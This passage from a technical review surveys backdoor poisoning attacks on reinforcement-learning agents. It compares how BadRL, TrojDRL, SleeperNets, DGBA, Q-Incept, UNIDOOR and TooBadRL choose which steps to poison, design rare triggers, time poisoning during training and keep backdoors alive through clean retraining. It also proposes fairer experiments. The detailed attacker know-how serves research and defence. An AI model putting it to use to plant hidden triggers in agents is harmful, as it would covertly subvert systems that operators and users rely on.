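The reason may be that too few poisoned steps show the target action. An attacker who can't override actions can only reward the target action when the agent happens to take it, and a competent agent almost never merges right in a state where doing so causes a crash. Nearly every poisoned step therefore records some other action with a reward of −40. The agent learns that the triggered state is worth about −40, so those other actions look no worse than average and the updates stop making them less likely. A similar failure occurred in *TrojDRL*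 when the attacker used only the +1 reward. The shortage would affect BadRL-M more than TrojDRL, because a random sample also includes moments when merging right is harmless and the agent sometimes tries it.

### Two problems with the comparison

BadRL-M also poisoned fewer steps than its budget allowed. Rathbun and colleagues report that its poisoning rate on Highway Merge was very low because few states there have a high attack value. TrojDRL and SleeperNets poisoned steps regularly. The 0.2% result therefore comes from an attack that selected different steps and poisoned far fewer of them, so we can't tell how much each difference mattered.

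Qbert gives better evidence because BadRL-M, which also began with a low poisoning rate there, was close to the 0.03% budget by the end of training. Its success rate was still only 47%, compared with 98% for TrojDRL. Slow early poisoning might explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it.

The other problem is that the SleeperNets test counts every state, while Cui and colleagues designed BadRL to work only in states the attacker chooses. In their Breakout experiment, the attacker showed the trigger in 0.47% of states. An agent that obeyed the trigger in those states and never took the target action elsewhere would score about 0.5%, even though the attack had worked as designed. A score of 0.2% on Highway Merge could therefore come from a backdoor that works in a handful of dangerous states. Rathbun and colleagues didn't measure success in those states separately, or how much return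 the agent lost when the trigger appeared.

The results for BadRL-M on Breakout show how much the set-up can matter. Cui and colleagues reported 93% success with 0.03% of steps poisoned, while Rathbun and colleagues got 41% with the same poisoning budget and a bonus of 1. The two versions used different tests and different hand-made triggers. Cui and colleagues also let the attacker force the agent to take the target action, which would have solved the shortage of examples.

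BadRL's original results are also hard to reconcile with the explanation based on the inequality. Cui and colleagues used a bonus equal to the smallest positive reward in each game and poisoned only states with high attack values, yet the full attack succeeded every time in four Atari games. Perhaps, because of discounting, the victim lost less by taking the target action in those states than their attack values suggest. The optimised trigger may also have pushed the agent towards the target action with little effect from the reward. Either way, a fixed bonus can sometimes work in states with a high attack value.

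Cui and colleagues attribute much of BadRL's effectiveness to how it chooses when to attack. They illustrate this with two Breakout frames, and standing still is harmful in only one of them. The frames show why timing affects how much damage a trigger does, but not whether choosing the timing helps plant the backdoor.

### DGBA with and without selection

The TurtleBot3 experiment gives the clearest result in favour of selection. Huang and colleagues trained PPO agents with a version of DGBA that poisoned a random 5% of steps instead of the 5% with the largest absolute advantages. They compared it with versions that lacked other parts of the attack, also on PPO agents.

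| Version of DGBA | Attack success | Clean success |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 83.5% | 89.1% |
| Random choice of steps | 51.6% | 90.2% |
| No variation in the patch's size, lighting or angle | 56.7% | 88.5% |
| One fixed patch instead of generated patches | 43.4% | 86.0% |

Choosing steps at random cut attack success by 32 percentage points and left clean success about the same. Doubling the poisoning rate of the full attack to 10% raised its success by only 5 points, to 88.7%. On this robot, choosing the steps well seems to have mattered more than poisoning twice as many. Huang and colleagues didn't test random choice at a higher rate, so we don't know how many more random steps it would need to match the full attack.

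They also don't report how many trials or training runs each figure is based on. If each version had 20 trials, a difference of 32 points would be unlikely to come from chance variation between trials. But two policies trained with the same method can differ a lot, as the Car Racing results show, and repeating the trials with one policy would not reveal that.

The choice of steps may also have affected the trigger patches. In each round, DGBA updates its image generator as well as the policy, partly by rewarding patches that bring the robot closer to the target behaviour in the chosen scenes. Choosing steps at random therefore also changes the scenes the generator trains on, so some of the 32 points could come from better patches.

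Even so, DGBA's result doesn't contradict the failures of BadRL-M, because the inequality does not apply to DGBA. DGBA uses a separate update that pushes the robot towards the target behaviour whatever the expected return, so the attacker doesn't use a bonus to outweigh future rewards. The attacker can therefore choose a scene just in front of an obstacle without adding reward to offset the crash.

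### Random choice in offline reinforcement learning

Zhao and colleagues made a similar comparison for CS-GBA, which ranks the steps of a fixed dataset by temporal-difference error. They poisoned 5% of the steps in both cases and measured the trained agent's return when the trigger appeared.

On the walking robot, with a trigger on every tenth step, the agent earned a return of 2,972 after random poisoning, close to its normal return, and far less after selective poisoning. The contrast was largest on the hopping robot, where the agent earned 1,031 after random poisoning and 33 after selective.

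These experiments measure lost return, not how often the agent obeyed the trigger. A low return could mean that selection made the backdoor more reliable, or that the agent learned more damaging actions from the selected steps. The distinction may not matter to an attacker who only wants to cause damage, but it matters for working out which steps make the backdoor easiest to learn.

CS-GBA also avoids the problem described by the inequality. Its attacker changes the recorded action but not the next state, so the agent doesn't see what the new action would have led to. Q-Incept's relabelling works the same way.

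This could explain why the results differ. Selection helped in DGBA and CS-GBA, where the attacker can teach an action without having to offset its consequences. It seems to have hurt in BadRL-M, where the attacker has to outweigh those consequences with a fixed bonus and the score picks the states where the consequences are worst. The pattern rests on only a few experiments, and the attacks also use different scores. Ranking by attack value might work well in an attack like DGBA, and ranking by advantage might work well with a fixed bonus, but no one has tested either combination.

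### Choosing when to show the trigger

*Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* provides separate evidence that selection helps after training. It tested policies that already had a backdoor, showing each one the trigger up to 100 times. The moments were chosen either at random or using the entropy of the policy's output, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the possible actions. The attacker could compute the entropy without access to the network's weights or a model of the environment.

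Timing the trigger by entropy did more damage than random timing, by more than 100% for a red patch and 31% for a Gaussian patch. Both kinds of attack used the same poisoned policies, so the difference can't be due to training. This supports the part of BadRL that decides when to use the trigger. It doesn't show whether the attacker should have poisoned similar moments during training, because the comparison began after both policies were trained.

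### Q-Incept without relabelling

Q-Incept selects steps, relabels actions and limits its false rewards to the normal range. When the researchers removed relabelling but kept everything else, including the selection rule, success on CAGE-2 with 1% of steps poisoned fell from 93% to less than 5%. TrojDRL did about as poorly under the same reward limits, so selection without relabelling was no better than choosing steps without regard to their scores.

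*Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks* concludes that relabelling is the most important part of the attack, ahead of the sampling and the rewards. The experiment shows that selection isn't enough on its own in this task. It is much weaker evidence on whether selection adds anything when combined with relabelling, because the researchers removed relabelling, the step that gives Q-Incept's score its purpose.

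Step 4 of the five-step example is a good move that the attacker would normally relabel as the target action. Without relabelling, the record keeps the original move with the lowest reward, but the good outcome still follows it. If that outcome is worth more than the lost reward, the agent learns that an action other than the target is a good choice when the trigger is present, which is the opposite of what the attacker wants. A random sample would include fewer of these steps, so selection could have made the version without relabelling worse while still helping the full attack.

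The paper doesn't include an experiment that keeps the relabelling but chooses the steps uniformly at random. Its test with an already trained $Q$ network on Highway Merge doesn't isolate the effect of step selection, because the attacker uses that network both to select steps and to decide which actions to relabel.

With relabelling, uniform sampling would probably do worse than selection. The attacker relabels a step only if its score is positive, and a random sample would contain many steps with scores near zero, where the outcome is weak evidence of whether the action was good. But the attacker could instead choose at random among steps with positive scores. This would still avoid bad outcomes without favouring extreme ones, and it might work almost as well as selection.

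### What a fair test would hold fixed

To measure the effect of selection, researchers would have to change the choice of steps and nothing else. The experiments above show several ways in which other things can change with it:

- **The trigger.** DGBA's generator learns from the chosen scenes, so the test should use a trigger that the researchers fix in advance.
- **The number of poisoned steps.** BadRL-M left much of its budget unused on Highway Merge. Both attackers should poison the same number of steps, rather than have the same upper limit.
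- **The false rewards and labels.** Both attackers should use the same bonus, the same adjustment for the future and the same rule for relabelling.
- **The share of steps that show the target action.** Selecting costly states can leave the attacker with almost no examples of it. If one group has half its steps showing the target action and the other has 1%, the comparison will mostly measure that difference.
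- **The timing within training.** A rule that finds few suitable states early on will poison later than a random one. Matching the number of poisoned steps in each part of training would remove this effect.

The researchers would then test every trained agent with the trigger in all states, and again with the trigger only in states where a bad action loses a lot of reward. Reporting both results would show whether selection produces a stronger backdoor or just one that works in fewer states. They would also need several training runs, since many of these attacks either work almost completely or fail.

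A useful third group would be agents poisoned in the states with the lowest attack values. The inequality implies that, with a small fixed bonus, these agents should obey the trigger more often than the others when it appears in all states, because the target action reduces return only slightly in the states they learned from. With SleeperNets' adjustment at $\alpha = 1$, that advantage should mostly disappear. If the agents poisoned in states with high attack values did best in both cases, the explanation given here for BadRL-M's poor results would be wrong.

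## Is it better to poison states the agent rarely visits?

Two attackers may poison the same number of steps, but one may do so in rarer states. The rarity of a state is separate from the rarity of the trigger. In Breakout, a grey square in the corner of the screen is a rare trigger even if it appears on a common frame, while a frame with one brick left is a rare state with or without the square. A rare trigger clearly helps the attacker, but the case for poisoning rare states is much weaker.

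### Why the trigger should not appear in clean training

The proofs for SleeperNets require a trigger that never appears in clean training, because Rathbun and colleagues give normal and triggered states separate reward rules. If the same observation could be both normal and triggered, the rules would conflict, and the target action might no longer be the best one in that state. An agent that did obey the trigger would also take the target action whenever that observation occurred without the attacker's involvement.

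In practice Rathbun and colleagues accept a trigger that is merely rare. They don't say how rare it has to be, but a rough calculation gives an idea. Suppose the trigger appears naturally in a share $n$ of training steps, and the target action loses $g$ of return there. The attacker poisons a share $\beta$ of steps, and with SleeperNets' full adjustment the false rewards favour the target action by $2c$. The agent can't tell natural appearances from planted ones, so on average it prefers the target action if

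$$2c\,\beta > g\,n$$

With a poisoning rate of 0.03%, a bonus of 1 and a loss of 6, the trigger must appear naturally in fewer than 0.01% of steps. An attacker who poisons a tenth as many steps needs a trigger ten times rarer.

*Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) similarly assumes that the trigger can change an observation only in directions in which normal states hardly vary. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), a defence for software that controls mobile networks, relies on the same assumption.

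### Triggers made of ordinary observations

Some attackers deliberately use triggers that the environment could produce by itself, such as a particular combination of ball position, speed and direction in Breakout. Ashcraft and Karra (2021) call these observation patterns "in-distribution" triggers in *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers*.

They tested the idea in LavaWorld, a grid in which the agent has to reach a green square without stepping in lava. A river of lava crosses the grid, and three more lava squares lie elsewhere. The trigger is a pattern in which those three squares form a cross or a T with the river. When the agent saw the trigger, it earned a reward only for walking into one of the pattern's lava squares. After 40 million frames of training, the agent reached the goal in 97 of 100 episodes without the pattern, and walked to the pattern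 in 94 of 100 episodes with it.

This result is consistent with the reasoning behind SleeperNets' assumption, because Ashcraft and Karra's attacker controls the training environment. The environment changed the reward every time the agent saw the pattern, so no clean experience counteracted the backdoor. But the agent would do worse in ordinary use if the pattern appeared by chance. Its 97% success rate comes only from episodes without the pattern. If the pattern appeared in 5% of ordinary episodes, overall success would fall to about 92%.

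In another of their experiments, the trigger was common. In Pursuit, several agents cooperate to surround a moving target. Ashcraft and Karra retrained one agent to seek the position one step short of surrounding the target, and penalised it for taking the final step. The agent learned to keep entering that position without surrounding the target. Any competent pursuer passes through this position, so an agent with this backdoor could hardly do its normal task.

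Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, therefore add the conditions that the trigger should be exceedingly rare in nature and that the attacker should be able to bring it about. When they repeated the LavaWorld attack, the clean and backdoored agents both succeeded in about 95% of 1,000 episodes without the trigger. Their Breakout trigger, a missing tile in the wall of bricks, looks like part of the game, but the game's mechanics never produce it in practice. So a trigger can look ordinary and still satisfy the assumption that it never appears in clean training.

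An attacker can also make a rare trigger by combining common events:

- In Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020), in *Stop-and-Go*, the triggers are physically plausible combinations of vehicle speeds and positions, which a malicious driver can set up near a self-driving car. The car's ordinary reward fell by at most 1%.
- In *PNAct* (2025), a robot normally sees vases in random positions, and particular positions serve as the trigger.
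- In Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Fox in the Henhouse*, the trigger is a sequence of legal moves by another player, whom the attacker controls. With triggers making up 3% of the training data, the attack's success rate peaked above 90%.

Longer sequences are rarer. If an opponent chose each move at random from six options, a particular sequence of four moves would have a 1 in 1,296 chance of starting at any given step. Real players don't move at random, so an attacker would have to check that the sequence isn't common in ordinary play.

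It is unclear whether natural triggers need more poisoning than artificial ones. Ashcraft and Karra often succeeded when 10% to 20% of the training data contained triggers, a far larger share than in most attacks on Atari games. But they also used 20% for an artificial trigger, a grey patch in a boxing game, and didn't look for the lowest rate that would work.

### What a mistake costs in a rare state

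The argument for poisoning rare states is that it better preserves the agent's normal performance. A backdoor can leak, meaning that the agent sometimes takes the target action when no trigger is present. A leak does less harm in a state the agent seldom reaches.

The performance-difference lemma makes this exact. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) names a 2002 paper by Kakade and Langford as one of the first to state it. The lemma writes the difference in return between two policies as a sum over states, in which each state counts in proportion to how often the agent visits it. Let $N(s)$ be the number of times per episode that the backdoored agent is expected to visit state $s$, and $\varepsilon(s)$ the chance that it takes the target action there without a trigger. If the agent otherwise plays perfectly and there is no discounting, the lemma gives

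$$V_{\pi^*}(s_0) - V_{\pi^+}(s_0) = \sum_s N(s)\,\varepsilon(s)\,V_A(s)$$

Here $V_A(s)$ is the attack value, the return lost by taking the target action once.

We can show this by following the backdoored agent through an episode. At each step, we take the reward, add the best achievable return from the next state and subtract the best achievable return from the current one. On average, the result is zero after a best action and minus the attack value after the target action. When we sum these results over the episode, the best achievable return from each intermediate state is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The total is therefore the return the agent earned minus the return a perfect agent would expect at the start.

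The formula also accounts for mistakes that affect each other. In the five-step example, the attack values of steps 3 and 5 added up to more than the agent could lose. The formula avoids this overcounting because it weights step 5 by how often the agent still reaches it after going wrong at step 3.

Suppose the target action leaks into clean states 1% of the time:

| | Common state | Rare state |
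|---|---|---|
| Visits per episode | 100 | 0.02 (once in 50 episodes) |
| Return lost by one wrong action | 0.2 | 6 |
| Chance of a wrong action on each visit | 1% | 1% |
| Return lost per episode | 0.2 | 0.0012 |

One mistake in the rare state does 30 times as much harm, but the agent would make it only once in 5,000 episodes, so the leak there does about 1/167 as much harm per episode. A few hundred test runs would probably miss the mistake.

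Leaks may well be more frequent in rare states, because clean training includes few visits that could correct them. But even if the agent took the target action on every visit to the rare state, it would lose only 0.12 per episode, less than the 0.2 it loses in the common one.

Infrequent visits also limit what the attacker gains after training. If the trigger appeared on every visit and the agent always obeyed, the agent would lose 20 per episode in the common state and 0.12 in the rare one. Each appearance of the trigger does more damage in the rare state, which suits an attacker who wants to show it seldom, but that attacker has to wait an average of 50 episodes for a chance to use it.

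### Why rare states are harder to poison

An attacker can poison a state only when the agent visits it. In a training run of 10,000 episodes, each 1,000 steps long, a poisoning rate of 0.03% allows the attacker to poison 3,000 steps. If the agent visits a rare state about 200 times, poisoning every visit would use only a fifteenth of those steps and leave no clean examples from which the agent could learn to act normally there. If the agent visits a common state a million times, the attacker could poison all 3,000 steps there and alter only 0.3% of the visits.

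The attacker also knows less about rare states. *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2021) studies an attacker who estimates action values by watching the agent, and proves a bound on the error that shrinks with the square root of the number of times the attacker has seen an action in a state. In the example, the agent visits the common state 5,000 times as often, so the bound is about 71 times wider for the rare state if the actions occur in the same proportions. If the error could be up to 0.1 in the common state, it could be up to 7 in the rare state, which is more than the loss of 6 that made the rare state look worth attacking. Real errors can be much smaller than the bound, and a neural network can generalize from similar states. Still, an attacker who looks for extreme scores among rarely seen states will pick some of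 them by mistake.

The agent may also fail to apply in common states what it learns in rare ones. The attack would then score much lower on SleeperNets' measure of success, because common states dominate an average over whole episodes. Uniform poisoning suits that measure well, because a random sample of steps contains each state about as often as the agent visits it.

### Poisoning cost and exploration

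A body of theory covers how much poisoning an attacker needs, but only for attacks without triggers. In these attacks, the attacker wants the agent to adopt a whole target policy and measures the total poisoning over the entire training run.

Liu and Lai's attacker can replace the agent's action before the environment carries it out. When the agent follows the target policy, the attacker does nothing. When it tries something else, the attacker swaps in the worst available action, so that every departure from the target policy seems to turn out badly. An efficient learner then departs less and less often. Liu and Lai prove that the expected number of altered actions is at most

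$$\frac{\text{regret}}{\Delta_{\min}}$$

where regret is a limit on the total return the learner would lose while finding the best policy, and $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest gap, over all states, between following the target policy and taking the worst action. The proof requires this gap to be above zero. The attacker therefore pays mainly for the agent's exploration. In simulations with ten states and five actions, the cost grew only with the logarithm of the training time.

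*Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reaches a similar result for attackers who can also change rewards. The amount of poisoning needed over $T$ episodes grows roughly with $\sqrt{T}$, so a run 100 times as long needs about 10 times as much. If false rewards must stay within the normal range, changing only rewards or only actions sometimes fails, but changing both works.

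These attackers save effort by poisoning actions the agent rarely takes, but those actions may be in states it visits often. The results also don't carry over directly to backdoors. An agent that explores less will stop trying alternatives to the target policy, but it will see triggered observations only if the attacker keeps creating them.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) address rare states more directly in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*. Their attacker can change only rewards and wants the agent to take particular actions in a few target states. A fixed attack always makes the same change for a given state and action, so it has to wait for the agent to reach the target states. An adaptive attack tracks the agent's value estimates and uses rewards to steer it there, beginning with the target state farthest from the agent's starting point. On chains of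 3 to 12 states, the time needed to teach the target policy grew roughly exponentially with chain length for the best fixed attack the researchers found and linearly for the adaptive one.

Zhang and colleagues also trained an attacker by reinforcement learning, without giving it the luring strategy. This attacker never taught the agent all the target actions, and succeeded only in target states that the agent visited often. They think it failed to find the other target states. Luring solves this problem, but it changes where the agent goes during training, which could disturb the normal behaviour that a backdoor attacker wants to preserve.

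*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for whether an attacker can impose a target policy with little poisoning. The test ignores states that the target policy never reaches, but treats all others alike regardless of how often they are visited. A state visited once in 50 episodes can make the attack infeasible just as easily as one visited 100 times per episode.

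### The missing experiment

No one seems to have published an experiment that selects which steps to poison by how often the agent visits their states. Huang and colleagues rank steps by advantage, BadRL ranks them by attack value, and *UNIDOOR* (2025), another backdoor attack, poisons at fixed intervals or with a fixed probability.

BadRL comes closest to testing this because it targets dangerous states, some of which a good agent avoids and so rarely visits. But its failure on Highway Merge with a hand-made trigger doesn't isolate the effect of rarity, because the chosen states were also dangerous and the attacker poisoned fewer steps.

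A direct test would poison the same number of steps in common and rare states with similar attack values, then compare the results. This would be simplest in a small grid world, where researchers can count visits exactly. In a video game, almost every frame is slightly different, so researchers would first have to decide which frames count as the same state, and the result could depend on that choice.

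## When in training should poisoning start, and when can it stop?

Some states appear only late in training. In Breakout, the agent has to play well before it sees a wall with one brick left, so an attacker who wants to poison that frame has to wait. Timing also matters for common states, because the same poisoned step can affect an unskilled agent differently from a skilled one.

### What changes as the agent learns

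At the start of training, the agent tries all its actions about equally often. This helps an attacker who can't override the agent's choices. If the agent picks evenly among four actions, 1,000 poisoned steps include about 250 examples of the target action, compared with about 10 if a trained agent takes that action only 1% of the time in the same states.

Early poisoning also has drawbacks. The agent's value estimates are still poor, so any score based on them is unreliable. The false rewards may also keep the agent from learning its ordinary task. *UNIDOOR* argues that this is likely, since the backdoor is much easier to learn than the task. The backdoor links one pattern to one action and needs no planning. A backdoor planted early also has to survive more clean updates.

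Late in training, the policy has settled and the network is often harder to change. Kiourti and colleagues' attack failed on Breakout when they did all the poisoning in one phase. Newer attacks with a delayed start avoid this by continuing to poison until training ends.

### Two rules for a delayed start

In *UNIDOOR*, the attacker first watches for a short period without changing anything, which the paper calls "initial freezing". In the experiments, this period ends after 10 episodes or once the agent's clean return has risen 5% of the way from a poor policy's level to the task's target. The second condition is for tasks in which the agent makes no progress at first. The attacker then poisons single steps at fixed intervals or with a fixed probability, whatever the state, and overrides the agent's action in some of those steps.

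The attacker also adjusts the size of the false reward during training. The false reward usually starts midway between the smallest and largest rewards the attacker saw while waiting. The attacker expects the agent to learn the backdoor by halfway through training and the ordinary task by three-quarters of the way. If the backdoor is behind this schedule while the task is ahead of it, the attacker raises the false reward. Later, the attacker lowers it if the clean return is too low and still falling.

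In *TooBadRL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the attacker waits until the agent stops improving. The attacker measures the clean return at regular intervals and uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to compare the latest group of scores with the group before it. The test pairs up the scores and checks whether the differences lean consistently in one direction. For example, if each group has six scores and all six have risen, the p-value is 0.03, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the attacker keeps waiting. If three have risen and three have fallen by similar amounts, the p-value is far above 0.05 and the attacker starts poisoning.

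This rule can fail because scores can be flat before the agent starts learning as well as after it finishes. In MountainCar, a weak car has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb a hill. An untrained agent may fail every attempt for a long time, and its flat scores could pass the test for a plateau. UNIDOOR's 5% threshold avoids the problem by requiring some progress first.

Once poisoning has begun, the attacker in *TooBadRL* also changes how often it happens. If the measured success rate is below half its target, the attacker shortens the gap between poisoned steps. For example, a success rate of 20% would shorten a gap of 100 steps to about 56. If the success rate is adequate but the clean return is below half its target, the attacker lengthens the gap.

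### Does waiting help?

*UNIDOOR* tested its attack with and without the initial wait. Here and below, clean return is scaled so that 0% is a poor policy's return and 100% is a good policy's.

| Tasks | Success with wait | Success without | Clean return with wait | Clean return without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six single-agent control tasks | 85.5% | 85.4% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Two multi-agent games | 53.3% | 17.4% | 94.4% | 100% |
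| Three simulated robots | 88.8% | 91.0% | 89.7% | 94.4% |

The paper says removing the wait is harmful to varying degrees, but only the multi-agent results fit that description. Even in those results, the backdoor became weaker but the clean return rose, whereas under the argument for waiting, starting at once should have hurt the ordinary task. The attacker also uses the rewards seen during the wait to set the first false reward, so removing the wait may have changed the rewards as well as the timing.

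Li and colleagues found a much larger effect. They trained PPO agents on four tasks and delayed poisoning by between 0% and 50% of training. With no delay, the success rate rose quickly, but the clean return stayed low on all four tasks and near zero throughout on Hopper, the one-legged hopping robot. With delays of more than about 40% to 50%, both measures came close to their best values. The adaptive rule did about as well as the best fixed delay.

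They also varied the threshold for the plateau test from 0.05 to 0.10, and the harmonic mean of attack success and clean return stayed between 0.94 and 1.00. Small changes to the threshold therefore don't matter much, but this result doesn't show how well the attack would work if the test were badly wrong and started the attack during the first few episodes.

The two sets of results are hard to reconcile. Both papers trained PPO agents on Acrobot, Pendulum and Bipedal Walker, yet *UNIDOOR* lost nothing on average across its six control tasks by starting to poison immediately. This may be because UNIDOOR's attacker lowers the false reward when performance on the ordinary task drops, while TooBadRL's attacker uses a large fixed one. The size of the reward matters on Hopper, where *UNIDOOR* reported a clean return of 98% when the attacker substituted the task's smallest positive reward, 44%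 with rewards of +1 and −1, and 22% when the attacker added 10 to the reward for the target action.

TooBadRL's rule for the frequency of poisoning may also have contributed. The success rate is usually low at the start of training, so the rule increases poisoning while the agent is trying to learn the task. Early and late starts can therefore differ in the number of poisoned steps as well as in timing, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. A delay may mainly help attacks that use large rewards or poison heavily at first.

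### Poisoning an agent that has finished training

An attacker can also wait until training is over, then download the agent, plant a backdoor with further training and publish the altered version. *Angel or Demon* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared this with planting a backdoor during the original training. They ran TrojDRL, BadRL, SleeperNets and UNIDOOR against PPO agents, poisoning at most 0.4% of steps. The table shows results averaged over the four attacks.

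| Tasks | Success, during training | Success, afterwards | Clean return, during training | Clean return, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four classic control tasks | 69.8% | 73.6% | 97.1% | 100% |
| Lunar Lander and Bipedal Walker | 60.8% | 23.4% | 96.5% | 100% |
| Three simulated robots | 59.5% | 17.8% | 86.7% | 74.5% |

(The paper gives two different figures for SleeperNets on Lunar Lander and Bipedal Walker during training. Using the other one would lower 60.8% to 56.8%.)

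Timing made little difference on the simplest tasks, but on the others, an agent that had finished training was much harder to poison. *UNIDOOR* reports a similar drop on Bipedal Walker, from 89% success to 33%. The 33% is an average over attacks that either worked completely or failed completely. We can tell because the clean return was 100%, so partial successes would have pushed the average harmonic mean of success and clean return above 33%, but it was also 33%.

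*UNIDOOR* attributes the drop to a loss of plasticity, the network's ability to keep learning. Too little exploration can't fully explain the drop, because all the attacks compared overrode the agent's action in some poisoned steps. These overrides matter when actions are continuous. Without them, UNIDOOR's success on the simulated robots fell from 89% to 42%, even though poisoning began early in training.

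The robot results also cast doubt on whether a backdoor can be added to a settled policy without harming it. When Ma and colleagues used TrojDRL on a Hopper agent that had finished training, the success rate was 79% but the clean return was only 2%. Li and colleagues, who also waited for the policy to settle, report 98% success on Hopper with a clean return of 94%. Their attack used an optimised trigger and adjusted the poisoning frequency as it ran, and either could explain the better result. An agent that has just reached a plateau may also be easier to change than one whose training ended long ago.

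### Pausing once the backdoor works

The SleeperNets attacker poisons from the start, pauses whenever the measured success rate is 100%, and resumes if it falls. With this schedule, Rathbun and colleagues went from a budget of 0.03% to an overall poisoning rate of 0.001% on Breakout, and from 0.005% to 0.0006% on bitcoin trading.

If the attacker poisons 0.03% of steps when active and the average over the whole run is 0.001%, the poisoning was active for only about a thirtieth of the run. On bitcoin trading, it was active for about 12% of the run. For the rest of the time, the agent trained only on clean steps and the measured success rate was 100%. The backdoor therefore survived at least some clean training, but the attacker was always ready to resume poisoning, and the averages don't show how long the pauses lasted.

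TrojDRL and BadRL followed the same rule in this comparison. The rule reduces poisoning most for whichever attack reaches 100% first, while an attack that never reaches it keeps using its budget. Comparing the 0.001% with the 0.025% in the original *TrojDRL* experiments would therefore be misleading, because the attacker in those experiments followed a fixed schedule and never paused. With a rule for pausing, that attack might have needed fewer steps too.

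The rule also assumes that the attacker can measure the attack's success during training. An attacker who controls the training machine could do this by separately testing the agent on a recorded episode with the trigger added. An attacker who only supplies the simulator can't run the agent's network separately, and would have to show the trigger during play and watch the response.

*UNIDOOR* measures success in this second way. After each test, the attacker moves a running estimate 1% of the way towards the latest result. Even if the agent obeyed every time, the estimate would take about 350 tests to rise from zero to 97%. In a run of 10 million steps, a poisoning rate of 0.001% is only 100 steps, so an attacker who measured success like this could show the agent more triggers in tests than in poisoned steps. The lowest published rates are therefore realistic only for an attacker who can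 test the agent without leaving triggers in its training data.

### Does the backdoor survive later clean training?

*UNIDOOR* tested persistence more strictly by training backdoored agents further without any poisoning, for 1 million steps on Acrobot and 5 million on Pendulum. The attack success rate fell gradually, but the backdoor did not disappear, and the clean return hardly changed. Souly and colleagues saw a similar slow decline in their language model.

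The experiment also included a version of retraining that repeatedly changes the learning rate, which had worked well against backdoors in other kinds of networks. The agent began to forget the backdoor sooner than with ordinary retraining, but the attack's success rate fell less overall. The clean return dropped sharply and did not recover.

A measurement by Ma and colleagues suggests why forgetting can be slow. They computed how training on each of 64 states would change the network's weights, and compared the directions of those changes. A similarity of 1 means that two states change the weights in the same direction, and 0 means that the directions are unrelated. In the example they show, the similarity between the triggered state and the clean ones was close to 0, so a small update on clean states would barely change the response to the trigger. This is one example from one agent, and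 small effects can still add up over millions of steps.

This protection differs from the one BadRL's optimised trigger was meant to provide. When the directions are unrelated, ordinary training neither reinforces the backdoor nor quickly erases it.

### Methods that keep a network able to learn

Many modern agents include methods designed to preserve plasticity, and these could also affect backdoors. Ma and colleagues tested seven of them in 9,024 training runs, covering 47 backdoor designs and the same four attacks. They applied the methods while the attacker was planting the backdoor, so the results measure how easily an agent acquires a backdoor, not whether it keeps one through later clean training.

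Most of the methods changed attack success only modestly when the attacker poisoned the original training. They had a larger effect when the attacker poisoned an agent that was already trained. The table gives the average attack success rate in that case.

| Method | Classic control | Lunar Lander and Bipedal Walker | Simulated robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6% | 23.4% | 17.8% |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) | 68.4% | 29.5% | 32.6% |
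| Weight clipping | 60.4% | 27.6% | 9.6% |
| Shrink and perturb | 72.6% | 19.5% | 10.8% |
| Resetting inactive neurons (ReDo) | 73.6% | 21.3% | 15.2% |
| Spectral normalisation | 63.1% | 24.3% | 15.7% |
| Weight decay | 72.0% | 25.1% | 16.3% |
| Layer normalisation | 72.9% | 17.8% | 12.5% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that SAM strengthens backdoors and the other six methods weaken them. This fits the results on the robot tasks, where SAM nearly doubled the attack success rate and raised the clean return from 75% to 81%. However, the gain of 15 percentage points in attack success is about the same size as the standard deviations. On the classic tasks, SAM reduced attack success.

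Weight clipping doesn't fit the conclusion either. It raised average attack success on Lunar Lander and Bipedal Walker, and in a separate test with TrojDRL on those tasks, attack success rose from 18% to between 24% and 31% at every setting. The paper's text calls this mitigation, apparently because the clean return fell to between 83% and 91%, which makes the attack less useful to an attacker who cares about normal performance.

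Weight clipping, shrinking and resets weaken a backdoor by directly disturbing the network's weights. Ma and colleagues found that a backdoor depends on a small number of unusually large weights, which clipping reduces. Resetting inactive neurons can also weaken a backdoor, because the neurons that respond to the trigger may be mostly inactive during ordinary play. The agent then has to relearn the backdoor and the ordinary task at the same time. A fully trained network tends to have larger weights, so clipping changes more of them than it would early in training.

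Spectral normalisation, weight decay and layer normalisation make the network respond more similarly to triggered and clean states, so clean updates also change what the agent does when it sees the trigger. This makes the backdoor less stable while the attacker is planting it. With spectral normalisation, the direction scores in the 64-state example rose from near 0 to near 1.

SAM works differently. Before each update, it moves the weights a small distance in the direction that increases the training error, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This steers training away from solutions that a small change in the weights would ruin. A rare trigger with a large false reward creates a steep, narrow feature in the training error, and SAM exaggerates the gradient along it. In a simplified setting, Ma and colleagues prove that SAM multiplies a poisoned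 step's push towards the backdoor by

$$1 + \frac{\rho\,\lambda\,\lVert r\rVert^2}{\lVert g\rVert^3}$$

Here $\rho$ is the size of the trial move, $\lambda$ is how sharply the error curves in the backdoor's direction, $g$ is the gradient of the whole batch, and $r$ is the part of that gradient that comes from clean steps. If $\rho = 0.01$, $\lambda = 50$, $\lVert g\rVert = 1$, and nearly all of the gradient comes from clean steps, the push is about 1.5 times as strong.

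The proof assumes that all poisoned steps push the weights in exactly the same direction and that the error curves upwards in that direction, independently of the clean task. It also assumes plain gradient steps, while the experiments used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step. The formula isn't specific to backdoors, so SAM should amplify any rare signal with these properties, including legitimate ones such as a rarely seen hazard.

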